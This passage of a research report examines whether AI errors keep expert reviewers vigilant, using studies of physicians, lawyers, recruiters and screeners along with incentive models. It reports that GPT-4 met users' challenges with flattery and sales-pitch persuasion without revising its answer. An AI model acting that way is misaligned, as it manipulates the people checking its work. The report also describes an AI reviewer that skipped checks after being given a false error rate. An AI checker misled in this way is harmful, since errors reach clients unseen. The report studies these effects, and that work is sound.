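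In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery, on 20 brain scans, once with AI and once without. On some scans, the AI marked a harmless feature as a suspected aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as clear in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

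The false alarms did not sway the very experienced readers as a group. But there were very few of these readers, and a false alarm about a particular spot is one of the easier errors to reject, because the reader can look and see whether anything is there.

### Citations that seem to support an error

Many professional tools now show their sources so that experts can check them. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of checking in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They recruited 46 physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw the answer from CORA, a retrieval system, and the passages it cited. The physicians judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

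Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. To see when they had been right to listen, the researchers used two measures that cover only cases where the advice could have changed the outcome:

- *Relative AI reliance* covers the decisions where the physician was initially wrong and CORA was right. It is the share in which the physician switched to CORA's answer.
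- *Relative self-reliance* covers the decisions where the physician was initially right and CORA was wrong. It is the share in which the physician kept the right answer.

A perfect reviewer would score 100% on both measures. Someone who accepted everything would score 100% on the first and zero on the second, and someone who ignored CORA would do the reverse. The physicians scored 64.3% and 64.6%, so they were not simply deferring to CORA. But their behaviour depended heavily on whether they thought at least one citation supported its answer.

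| | Saw a supporting citation | Saw no supporting citation |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted right advice | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Resisted wrong advice | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When the physicians saw no support for a wrong answer, they almost always kept their own correct answer. When they thought a citation supported the wrong answer, they gave up the correct one in 15 of 23 cases. These physicians had read the cited text and considered whether it supported the answer, which is more than many of the lawyers in Charlotin's database did. Chanda and colleagues think the problem arises because a passage can discuss the right disease and drug without containing the fact that settles the question. A junior lawyer could make the same mistake with the memo's claim about Rule 4(a)(5) by opening the rule, seeing that it is about extensions and moving on.

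The effect is large, but the comparison rests on only 48 decisions, and the uncertainty range for the 34.8% figure runs from 17% to 53%. The researchers also didn't assign good and bad citations at random. A more plausible wrong answer would probably persuade a physician and make its citations look better, so the citations may not have caused the switch. No group saw CORA's answers without citations, and the physicians were told not to look anything up, though they could have done so in a clinic.

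The study's counts also give a detection rate for all of CORA's mistakes. CORA was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions. In 48 of those, the physician had the right answer before seeing CORA's, and in 31 the physician kept it. In the other 44, the physician had also started out wrong and never reached the right answer. So q was 31 out of 92, or 34%, almost the same as in Biro's experiment.

### Why some errors are easier to find

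Unlike a physician answering a multiple-choice question from memory, a lawyer reviewing a memo can look things up, but how much this helps depends on the error. A search is usually enough to catch a fabrication like *Dunmore*. David Howorth of the software company Avvoka, quoted in the Law Gazette (2026), calls invented citations the most obvious kind of AI error because "a cited rule either exists or it doesn't". But the search requires access to the right database, and Liu and colleagues warn that litigants without commercial subscriptions are at a disadvantage.

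Misstatements take longer to find because the reviewer has to read the source. In *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025), a study of American public defenders, one lawyer described this problem with the AI tools in Westlaw and LexisNexis. A tool asked whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence might reply that the state's courts are split and cite a case, but "the case does not say what the AI assistant said it says". The case is real, so searching for it would not reveal the error.

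To measure how much harder misstatements are for a machine to catch, Liu and colleagues planted errors in 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs and asked language models to find them. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports that GPT-5, when it could search legal databases and the web, caught every citation to a non-existent case and 97.1% of those with the wrong case name, but only 84.0% of misrepresented cases and 82.6% of misquotations. Since a computer doesn't tire partway through a brief, these differences come from the errors themselves rather than from declining effort.

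The system also raised many false alarms. Its overall scores imply that only about 41% of its warnings were correct, so a lawyer using it would spend more time checking sound citations than bad ones. But it found more than ten citation typos that the human authors had missed in briefs written before language models existed, which shows that human checking was imperfect even for errors anyone could look up.

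Omissions are even harder to catch, because the draft contains nothing to look up. Williams reports that a New York judge named "jurisdictional slippage" as a major problem in AI-generated filings, such as when they ignore appellate decisions that bind the court. Every case in such a filing could be real and accurately described. Williams contrasts this with older software that picks out the relevant documents from a fixed collection, which a lawyer can recheck to measure what the software missed. A legal memo has no such collection, so the lawyer has to redo the research to find what it left out.

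A clinical note is easier to check because a transcript records everything the patient and doctor said, but language models still often miss omissions. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) made pairs of notes that were identical except for one error, and had language models score each note against the transcript. The models gave the flawed note the lower score 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact was missing, barely better than chance at the low end of that range. About a third of the facts in real notes appeared in more than one place, so a finding missing from the examination section may still appear in the summary and make the note look complete.

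Doctors may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues note that the physicians in Biro's experiment caught omissions about as often as factual errors, though they did badly at both. Only five of the 20 flagged the draft that missed the child's ketoacidosis. The child's symptoms were in the message above the draft, so the physicians could redo the work by reading a few lines and thinking about them. A lawyer could find the memo's missing 60-day exception by reading the next paragraph of the rule, but finding an appellate decision that the memo never mentions could take a day. The experiment used four short messages, so it can't show how lawyers would handle such a search.

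Omissions are also common. In three audits by human reviewers, they made up between 54% and 86% of the errors in AI-written notes. Fox and colleagues' own count of three commercial scribes, which used a stricter standard, put the share at 23.1%. If the human audits are closer to the truth, omissions are both the most common type of error and the type that takes the most work to find.

Bergman and colleagues, who work for a scribe vendor, compared AI notes with clinicians' notes for 385 consultations in five countries. An automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the AI notes, while clinicians working without assistance found them in 6.2%. The clinicians may have caught more than the quarter of bad notes that this ratio suggests, because some of the extra notes the reviewer flagged may contain only trivial faults, or none. Fox and colleagues raised the share of suspected errors that a model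 confirmed from 9% to 79% just by changing its instructions. The vendor deliberately chose two methods of differing sensitivity and treats their results as bounds on the true rate, which is unknown because no errors were planted.

### Lawyers, consultants and programmers

Outside medicine, the evidence is thin. As Williams noted, studies of legal AI don't measure whether lawyers catch errors, and court decisions show only the errors that lawyers missed. Some experiments with law students come close to measuring this, but none included planted errors for the students to find.

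In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, upper-level students completed six legal tasks with a retrieval tool called Vincent AI, with OpenAI's o1-preview, or with no AI. Both tools improved the quality of the work. AI World reports that the students using Vincent handed in about as many hallucinations as those using no AI, but that those using o1-preview introduced new ones. These figures count only the errors left in the finished work, so they don't show whether the students using Vincent caught many hallucinations or had few to catch.

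Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* describes a second trial, with about 100 students. In the last task, the students had 20 minutes to revise their own memos with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who commented on a draft of the study, reports that many of the memos got modestly worse. AI tended to improve the weakest students' work but could make the strongest students' work worse. Evidently some capable students accepted changes they should have rejected. But they were in a hurry, the subject was an obscure branch of property law, and a worse memo doesn't necessarily contain a hallucination.

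A different problem arose in a study of 72 Boston Consulting Group employees, which Walsh describes in *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*. The consultants used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. Kate Kellogg of MIT and her colleagues logged all 4,339 prompts and examined how the model responded when the consultants questioned its recommendation. Its first replies added statistics in support of the answer. If the consultants persisted, the replies included apologies, flattery and promises of transparency, but the conclusion stayed the same. With further questions, the arguments became more varied, until the exchange resembled a sales pitch.

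The consultants thought they were checking the answer, but their only source was the model that had produced it. The Louisiana lawyer who asked Claude to correct its own quotations made a similar mistake. Walsh gives no figures for how many consultants changed their minds or ended up with the wrong brand, so the study shows that GPT-4 generated arguments for its answer when challenged, but not how often those arguments persuaded anyone. A model would also generate arguments for a correct answer. Checking facts outside the chat is sound advice whether the model is right or wrong.

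None of these experiments tested programmers. Willison's argument about invented functions suggests that programmers should be good at catching errors that stop a program from running. They may be no better than physicians at catching silent errors, which they have to find by reading the code.

### When the system is better than its reviewer

In Chanda and colleagues' study, CORA was usually right when it and the physicians disagreed, contrary to what calling the expert a safety net assumes. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), while the physicians who had seen its answers were right in 82.6%. Seeing those answers made the physicians more accurate than they had been alone, but if these had been real decisions, patients would have fared better with CORA's answer alone.

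The formula for residual error leaves out this possibility because it counts only the model's mistakes. A reviewer can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. If r is the share of right outputs that end up wrong after review, then

residual error = p(1 − q) + (1 − p)r

In this study, CORA was wrong in 12.5% of decisions (p), and the physicians caught 33.7% of those errors (q). They gave a wrong final answer in 67 of the 644 decisions where CORA was right, so r was 10.4%. The errors they missed made up 8.3% of all decisions and the errors they added made up 9.1%, for a total error rate of 17.4%. Without any review, the error rate would have been 12.5%.

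Suppose a model gets a fraction p of its answers wrong, and a reviewer corrects a fraction q of the wrong answers but spoils a fraction r of the right ones. Review reduces error only if pq is greater than (1 − p)r, and this gets harder as models improve. If a model is wrong 1% of the time, even a reviewer who corrects every mistake will add more errors than they remove if they spoil just over 1% of the right answers.

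Trials with open-ended cases support the same conclusion. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave some physicians access to GPT-4 and others only conventional resources. The physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and the others 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a later trial in which physicians benefited from AI, whether it gave its opinion before or after theirs, but did not clearly outperform the AI alone.

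The gap may now be wider. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) describes a study in *Science* that compared the company's MAI-DxO system with generalist physicians on simulated cases, which both worked through by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time and physicians with reference materials 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

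Suppose a physician and the system both diagnosed 100 of the hard cases at those rates. The system would be right and the physician wrong in at least 47 of them, and the reverse would be true in at most 17. A physician who overruled the system at every disagreement would therefore do far more harm than good. Specialists would probably do better than generalists, and a real patient may tell a doctor something that no simulated case contains, but these advantages would have to be large to make up the difference.

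Reviewers can still be useful. Sánchez describes a Swedish mammography trial with more than 100,000 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, versus 5.0 with the standard reading by two radiologists, and their reading workload fell by 44%. The trial didn't test AI alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists contributed, but the combination clearly did better than the usual practice.

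A reviewer who is less accurate than the system overall can still help by knowing when to overrule it. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study tried to do this by looking for support in the citations. When they disagreed with CORA and saw no support, they resisted 23 of its 25 wrong answers but also failed to adopt 33 of its 50 right ones. CORA was right twice as often as the physicians in these disagreements.

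The physicians were relying on memory, but a lawyer can check a citation against the source. Even a lawyer who knows much less about appeals than the model does can establish that *Dunmore* isn't in the database, or that the memo misstates Rule 4(a)(5). Corrections based on the source carry little risk of replacing a right answer with a wrong one. Overruling the memo's reading of an ambiguous case is riskier, because it depends on the lawyer's judgement being better than the model's.

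## Whether more accurate systems make experts less careful

Proponents of the safety-net view predict that experts will check less as errors become rarer. If the share of errors they catch falls far enough as the error rate falls, a more accurate system leaves more errors in the finished work. The evidence that experts check less is stronger than the evidence for any other part of the safety-net case, though most of it comes from people who were not reviewing a language model's text.

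### Why a sensible reviewer checks less

Even experts who aren't lazy can become less careful as a system gets more accurate, because checking takes effort and a reviewer gains less by checking more reliable advice. Dell'Acqua (2022), in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, modeled this idea using a recruiter who has to decide whether to interview a job applicant.

In the model, a system gives each applicant a score s between 0 and 1. Scores for suitable applicants have the probability density a·s^(a−1), and scores for unsuitable ones have the density a·(1 − s)^(a−1). The number a measures the system's precision. At a = 1 the scores are random, and as a grows they come closer to perfect information. If half of all applicants are suitable, a recruiter who sees the score s should believe that the applicant is suitable with probability

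s^(a−1) / (s^(a−1) + (1 − s)^(a−1))

Statisticians call this updated belief the posterior. The recruiter can act on this belief immediately or study the application first. Studying the application always reveals the right answer but has a cost, C, less than half the value of a right decision.

Studying an application is worthwhile only if the posterior lies between C and 1 − C. Suppose C is 0.1. If the posterior is 0.95, a recruiter who interviews the applicant without studying the application will be wrong 5% of the time, an expected loss of 0.05. That is less than the 0.1 lost by studying the application to be certain, so the recruiter should not study it. If the posterior is 0.7, the expected loss is 0.3 and the recruiter should study the application. A more precise system pushes posteriors towards 0 and 1, so fewer applications are worth studying.

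The table shows the results for C = 0.1. The first column shows how often the system would be right if the recruiter never studied anything. The last column adds the wrong decisions to the effort of studying, both measured in wrong decisions per 100 applications.

| System right on its own | Applications studied | Wrong decisions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 80% | 1.0% | 9.0 |
| 85% | 49% | 1.6% | 6.5 |
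| 95% | 16% | 0.9% | 2.5 |
| 99% | 3% | 0.2% | 0.5 |

When the system improves from 75% to 85%, wrong decisions become more common, as the safety-net view predicts, but further improvement makes them rarer again. Dell'Acqua proves that the accuracy of decisions in this model follows a U-shape. Decisions are always right when the system is useless, because the recruiter studies everything, and when the system never errs.

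However, the last column falls at every step. The recruiter with the 85% system makes a few more mistakes, but the effort saved far outweighs the harm from those mistakes. Dell'Acqua's theorem counts only the decisions, which is reasonable if the mistakes fall on a client who doesn't benefit from the saved effort, but a client who pays by the hour might prefer the more accurate system.

For simplicity, Dell'Acqua also assumes that a recruiter who makes an effort is never wrong. He expects that a more realistic model would give a J-shape, with the same tension in the middle. But his second theorem, that a recruiter who underrates the system never decides less accurately than one who judges it correctly, also depends on this assumption. It holds because distrust leads the recruiter to study more, and in the model studying never leads to a wrong decision. In practice, distrust can reduce accuracy,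 as it did when physicians rejected right answers from the retrieval system CORA.

### A machine that leaves gaps

Two years earlier, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) argued in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* that a firm might deliberately use a worse system than it could build, so that an employee will work harder to cover for it. In this arrangement, which they call "unreliable AI", the firm lets the system make the final decision.

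In their model, the system finds the best project with probability E, and the employee finds one with a probability e that depends on effort. The employee's choice matters only when the system finds nothing, so effort becomes less worthwhile as E rises. In the simplest version, where the firm and the employee want the same project, the employee chooses e = 1 − E, and the firm's payoff is

E + (1 − E)²

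This value is 1 without AI, 0.75 when E is 0.5, 0.91 when E is 0.9, and 1 when the system is perfect. Athey and colleagues conclude that a firm would still prefer a perfect system if it could get one.

Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI* (2020) describes unreliable AI as a system that "makes bad decisions often enough to keep human coworkers on their toes". In Athey and colleagues' equations, though, a system that fails finds no project and makes no recommendation, so the employee knows that it has failed. This report calls that abstaining. The result therefore supports a system that abstains more often, not one that invents an answer. Athey and colleagues do consider wrong recommendations in a variant they call "antagonistic AI", where the employee has the final say and works harder to avoid the system's unwelcome choices. But an unwelcome choice motivates an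 employee only if the employee expects it, and a lawyer who relies on a fabricated case doesn't expect the fabrication.

### The experiment with recruiters

Dell'Acqua tested his prediction on 181 professional recruiters from an online freelance platform. He paid them their usual hourly rates, about $40 on average, and a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter reviewed 44 applications for a software job and chose whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested adults' mathematics, so he knew which choices were correct.

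He randomly assigned the recruiters to work without advice or with advice from an algorithm that was right about 75%, 85% or 100% of the time, and told them how accurate it was. They practised on 12 applications, with feedback after each decision, and the results cover the other 32. For each kind of advice, the table shows the average for recruiters without advice plus the estimated effect of that advice.

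| Advice | Right decisions | Score out of 10 | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 |
| 75% accurate | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 |
| 85% accurate | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 |
| Perfect | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 |

The recruiters with the 75% algorithm outperformed those with the 85% one by only a percentage point. If the algorithms had the same effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about half the time. The evidence is stronger on the ten-point score, which combines each decision with the recruiter's stated confidence. The corresponding probability for that score was 0.06, or 0.05 after further adjustments, and 0.05 is the usual threshold for significance. Part of that difference could come from confidence, since a recruiter who is surer of the same right decisions gets a higher score.

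The effect on effort is much clearer. Recruiters with the 75% algorithm spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% one, a statistically significant difference. They didn't open significantly more sections of the applications, so they seem mostly to have spent longer on the same information. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people work less carefully with better advice, but weak evidence that their decisions get worse as a result.

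The effect came from experienced recruiters. Among those who said they had considerable experience, the 75% algorithm improved accuracy by 3.1 points over no advice, and the 85% algorithm by only 1.0. Among the rest, the better algorithm helped more, with gains of 2.5 points against 0.4. This pattern fits the safety-net view, which is about experts. But the analysis included only 49 less experienced recruiters, spread over four conditions, so the difference between the groups could easily be noise.

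Perfect advice raised accuracy the most, which supports the case for eliminating errors. The gain over no advice was 12.5 points, four times as much as with the 75% algorithm. The recruiters knew the perfect advice was right more than 99% of the time, yet they overruled it in about 15% of cases and were wrong whenever they did. Experienced recruiters gained less than the others (10.9 points against 16.8), so the independence that may have helped them with flawed advice reduced their gain here.

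On its own, the 85% algorithm would also have been more accurate than everyone who used it. Its users were right 74% of the time, and recruiters with the 75% algorithm did only about as well as that algorithm alone. A firm that cared only about accuracy should have bought the 85% algorithm and followed it blindly, instead of choosing the 75% one to keep its recruiters alert.

The experiment also can't separate the effects of an algorithm's accuracy and its reputation. One group read that the firm was "very pleased" with the candidates its algorithm had selected, while another read only that the firm was "pleased". A warning about a good algorithm might have made recruiters just as careful as a worse algorithm did.

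### Does it happen with language models?

The results with recruiters may not carry over to work such as writing legal memos. A recommendation to interview someone is a single prediction that a recruiter can't look up, whereas a legal memo contains dozens of claims, many of which a lawyer can check against a source. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment by giving experts more and less accurate versions of the same language model. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) finds little research even on why and how everyday users check what these models write.

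*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) tested how people judged whether AI-generated answers were correct when given the full source document, passages retrieved from it or an explanation written by a language model. The passages and the explanations both made people faster, but the explanations also made them rely more on the answers and miss more of the wrong ones. This shows that a more persuasive presentation can make reviewers less careful. The study didn't vary how accurate the answers were, so it doesn't show whether greater accuracy has the same effect.

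Dell'Acqua and other researchers later deliberately chose a task that looked like ordinary consulting work but that GPT-4 handled badly, and gave it to management consultants with and without the model. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) reanalyses the results. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% of them got the right answer. With GPT-4 they took 30.9 minutes and 70.6% were right. With GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it, they took 26.2 minutes and 60.0% were right.

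The consultants worked faster but did worse, which is consistent with trusting the model too much. Lijo points out that they may have had little reason to check, since a wrong answer in an experiment has few consequences. The experiment also compared a poor tool with no tool, rather than two tools of different accuracy. Still, the model's many mistakes on this task didn't keep the consultants alert. This shows that professionals don't automatically become vigilant when a model performs badly, which is evidence against the safety-net view.

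### What it costs to buy vigilance

If reviewers become less careful because checking is no longer worth the effort, a firm could pay them more to check. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that this becomes more expensive as systems improve. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox. A rational firm may respond by delaying its use of AI, accepting occasional failures without human review, or choosing a less reliable system that keeps its staff engaged.

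Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. A simple example shows how it works. Suppose a reviewer who makes an effort e, between 0 and 1, catches that share of the errors, so that q = e. The effort costs the reviewer e²/2, and the firm pays a reward R for each output that is right after review. The reviewer's expected gain per output is

R(1 − p(1 − e)) − e²/2

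A little more effort raises the expected pay at the rate Rp and the cost at the rate e. The reviewer therefore stops where Rp = e, and the firm must offer

R = e/p

For the reviewer to catch half the errors (e = 0.5), the reward must be 5 when p is 10% and 50 when p is 1%. The effort costs the reviewer 0.125 in both cases. Most of the money rewards the reviewer for answers the model got right. At p = 1%, a reviewer who does nothing can expect to be paid 49.50 per output, and one who catches half the errors can expect 49.75.

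Yin and colleagues prove that when pay depends linearly on accuracy, it must grow at least in proportion to 1/p. They derive a weaker bound for all other accuracy-based pay rules. If the reviewer is indifferent to risk, pay under these rules must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/p. That logarithm only doubles when p falls from 10% to 1%.

This weaker result can hold only if each payment depends on a fixed number of outputs. Suppose the firm instead pays a bonus for a flawless batch, and lengthens the batch from 10 outputs at p = 10% to 100 at p = 1%. In the example, bonuses of about 8 and 82 produce the same effort as before, and the expected cost stays just under 0.5 per output. But a reviewer who works exactly as hard as the firm wants still loses the bonus about 40% of the time. The firm also has to do the reviewer's job of finding out whether all 100 outputs are right.

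The theorems also assume that pay can't be negative, but a court can fine a lawyer and a client can sue. If the reviewer pays a fine for each error that gets through, the fine must also equal e/p, or 50 when p is 1%, but the reviewer pays it less often as p falls, so the expected fine stays at 0.25 per output. Liability could therefore keep professionals checking without ever-larger salaries, provided that someone discovers the errors and the professionals take the threat seriously. Many of the lawyers in Charlotin's database checked nothing even though they faced such penalties.

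Bastani and Cachon's work also suggests that firms should want errors to occur in predictable places. In the example, one system could be wrong 1% of the time on every kind of task, while another is never wrong on nine tenths of its tasks and wrong 10% of the time on the rest. Both have the same overall error rate, but with the second system the firm needs to pay for checking only on the weak tasks, where a reward of 5 is enough. Yin and colleagues propose another remedy, covered later in this report, which is to plant known errors in the work.

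### Rare errors are easy to overlook

Incentives may not be the only problem, because people also miss rare things even when they are trying to find them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, showed this "low-prevalence effect" in a laboratory version of tasks such as screening luggage for knives. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did.

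In hospitals too, experts miss a larger share of problems when those problems are rare. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* describes a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, who added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a breast-screening service's normal work over nine months. Cancer is rare in that setting, and the readers missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half the cases showed cancer, they missed 12%.

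*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that people distinguish targets from harmless objects about as well when targets are rare as when they are common, but require more evidence before reporting one. The shift was large, at 1.8 standard deviations, although signs of publication bias suggest that the true figure is smaller. Professionals showed no detectable advantage over novices. The effect was stronger when people learned after every image whether they had been right, because the feedback repeatedly confirmed that there was nothing to find. Lawyers and doctors rarely get immediate feedback on an AI draft, so the effect may be weaker for them than in the laboratory.

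*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation, based on an experiment in which 60 people searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. If it is right, asking people to report targets they are less sure of would not help much, because their attention has already drifted.

When targets become rarer, people miss a larger share of them but usually miss fewer in total. In Wolfe and colleagues' experiment, people missed 3.5 targets per 100 images when targets were common (7% of 50) and 0.3 when they were rare (30% of one). If reviewers of AI drafts behaved like this, a system with fewer errors would lead to much better work even though the reviewers were less vigilant.

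As a target becomes rarer, the share that people miss can rise enough that more targets get through. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analyses millions of searches in Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players look for illegal items in luggage. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If the items appeared in exactly 1% and 0.15% of searches, players would miss the common item in 0.08% of searches and the rare one in 0.11%. These were different items, and some may have been harder to see. Still, the comparison shows that making one kind of error very rare doesn't guarantee that fewer get through.

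It isn't clear how far any of this applies to reading. A lawyer who searches a database for every citation will find that *Dunmore* is missing, however rare fabrications have become. The low-prevalence effect should matter more when a lawyer reads for anything that seems wrong, such as an omission or a misread case. But a lawyer could still decide to skip the database search because fabrications are rare.

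### When checking less does no harm

A lower detection rate can also be the result of a perfectly good decision. Lijo models a reviewer who searches a draft for an error and has to decide how long to keep looking. Suppose it takes five minutes on average to find an error that is there and ten minutes to fix it, while an error that gets through costs someone ten hours. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error:

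5 / (600 − 10) = 0.0085

Above that rate, the best plan leaves 0.85% of drafts wrong no matter how good the system is. At p = 10%, the reviewer spends about 12 minutes on each draft and catches 92% of the errors. At p = 1%, the reviewer spends less than a minute and catches 15%. The finished work is as accurate as before and takes less time, but a researcher who measured only q would conclude that the reviewer had stopped caring.

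Problems arise when the reviewer misjudges the error rate, p. If the true rate is 10% and the reviewer believes it is 1%, ten times as many errors get through, and the average loss is 33.5 minutes per draft, including the time lost to those errors. A reviewer who overestimates the error rate by the same factor wastes only about seven minutes. This gives the safety-net view some support, because an occasional visible error might prevent overconfidence, but publishing an accurate error rate would do the same without the error.

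In October 2026 Lijo tested the model's predictions on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. It checked short briefs that each contained nine financial figures, and it could look up any of them in the companies' filings. Its instructions were to count a lookup as three minutes lost and a missed error as ten hours lost, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

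When Lijo gave it the true error rate, the reviewer followed this arithmetic closely. At 2% it checked nothing in about three quarters of its reviews, at 5% it checked every figure in just over half, and from 10% upwards it checked every figure in all of them. When he told it the rate was 3% but it was really 30%, it made 7.2 fewer lookups per brief than when given the true rate, and errors got through in 22.5% of briefs rather than none. In another version, the instructions also told it to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified, but in 26 of 40 reviews it called the 3% figure unverified and still checked nothing.

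The reviewer corrected the error every time it looked up a figure that exposed one, so the decline came entirely from failing to look up those figures. The cause was a false belief about accuracy rather than accuracy itself. If the error rate had really been 3%, a reviewer that never checked anything would have let errors through in only 3% of briefs. The reviewer's instructions also stated its costs, and Lijo states that the test provides no direct evidence about people. It is more relevant to firms that have one AI check another's work, especially if they judge the AI being checked by its record on easier tasks.

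### How much care experts can afford to lose

Suppose a system is wrong 15% of the time and a careful expert catches 90% of its errors. The residual error is then 0.15 × 0.10, or 1.5%. A better system produces worse work only if its own residual error exceeds 1.5%, which requires its detection rate to fall below

1 − 0.015/p

where p is the better system's error rate.

| Better system's error rate | It does worse only if detection falls below |
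|---|---|
| 10% | 85% |
| 5% | 70% |
| 3% | 50% |
| 2% | 25% |
| 1.5% or less | Never |

A small improvement in accuracy is riskier than a large one. If the error rate falls only from 15% to 10%, a drop in the share of errors experts catch from 90% to 84% is enough to cancel the benefit. If the error rate falls to 3%, experts would have to miss more than half of the errors to cancel it. Below 1.5%, the better system can't do worse even if nobody reviews its work. In this example, the safety-net effect is therefore possible only at error rates between 1.5% and 15%. Many current error rates are still in or above that range, so the risk is real for now.

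The fewer errors experts catch to begin with, the narrower the range in which a more accurate system could make the finished work worse. Assuming that they catch 90% is generous. In both Biro's experiment and Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians caught only about a third. At that rate, a system that is wrong 15% of the time leaves 10% of the finished work wrong, so any system with an error rate below 10% would be an improvement even if experts caught none of its errors. The argument for keeping errors is strongest where experts already catch nearly all of them, but most of the evidence does not show experts doing so.

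This arithmetic leaves out correct answers that reviewers change to wrong ones, as the recruiters using Dell'Acqua's 85% accurate algorithm did. The remedy in that case is for reviewers to overrule the system less often, rather than for the system to make more errors.

A firm also has to know whether its system's error rate is above or below 1.5%. By the statistical rule Lijo uses, it would have to check about 200 outputs and find no errors to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1.5%. Those outputs would have to come from the kind of work the system will do.

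The strongest reply from the safety-net side is that errors don't all cost the same, and the ones that remain may be the worst. Suppose that of 100 memos, 12 contain a fabricated case and three leave out a crucial authority. A fabrication that gets through costs 1 unit, perhaps an embarrassing correction, while an omission costs 10 because the client misses a deadline. A careful lawyer catches 95% of the fabrications and 70% of the omissions, which is 90% of all the errors. The expected harm is

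(12 × 0.05 × 1) + (3 × 0.30 × 10) = 9.6

If the developers eliminate fabrication but leave the omissions, the error rate drops to 3%. According to the earlier table, the more accurate system does worse only if the lawyer catches fewer than 50% of errors. But if each omission counts as 10 units of harm, the total exceeds 9.6 once the lawyer catches fewer than 68% of them, a rate barely lower than before. If the lawyer relaxes and catches only 40%, the harm rises to 18, almost double. For the system to be safe without any review, omissions would have to affect fewer than one memo in 100.

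The fabrications did little harm in this example, and they may have prevented a lot if they kept the lawyer reading the sources. Nobody has measured whether obvious errors make experts better at finding subtle ones. The consultants' poor results with GPT-4 are a reason to doubt that they do, though GPT-4 may have made no obvious errors on their task.

People can also check more carefully when more is at stake. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that rewards weaken the low-prevalence effect, because people look harder for a rare target when finding it is worth more. In Lijo's model, a reviewer who loses more from missed errors also checks for longer and lets fewer through. Both effects depend on the person checking having a stake in finding the error. But when the lawyer saves time by not reading the 60-day rule, it is the client who loses the appeal.

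## Ways to keep outputs checked without relying on real errors

A firm can motivate its lawyers to look for errors by planting some itself. Planted errors could keep reviewers as alert as hallucinations might, but the firm knows where they are and can remove them before the work reaches a client. If this works, even someone who accepts that errors keep experts careful has no reason to want a tool that hallucinates.

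### Fake bombs in real luggage

Many airports already show security officers fake threats, because real bombs almost never turn up in luggage and people tend to miss what they rarely see. A system called threat image projection inserts a prerecorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the images of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. When an officer suspects a prohibited item and presses a button, the screen immediately shows whether the item was fake. If it was, the officer inspects the bag again without it. The idea is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales quote the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who noted in 1964 that people had often suggested something similar for radar monitors.

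Because the airport knows how many fake items it has inserted, it can measure the detection rate, q, directly. In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed 1.2 million fake items screened by 728 officers at a European airport over four years. They compared the officers' scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Officers who found more of the fake items also found more of the real ones. An officer who scored one standard deviation higher had almost 50% higher odds of passing a covert test. But the officers found a smaller share of real items (79%) than of fake ones, so a firm whose lawyers catch 90% of planted errors should expect them to catch fewer than 90% of real ones.

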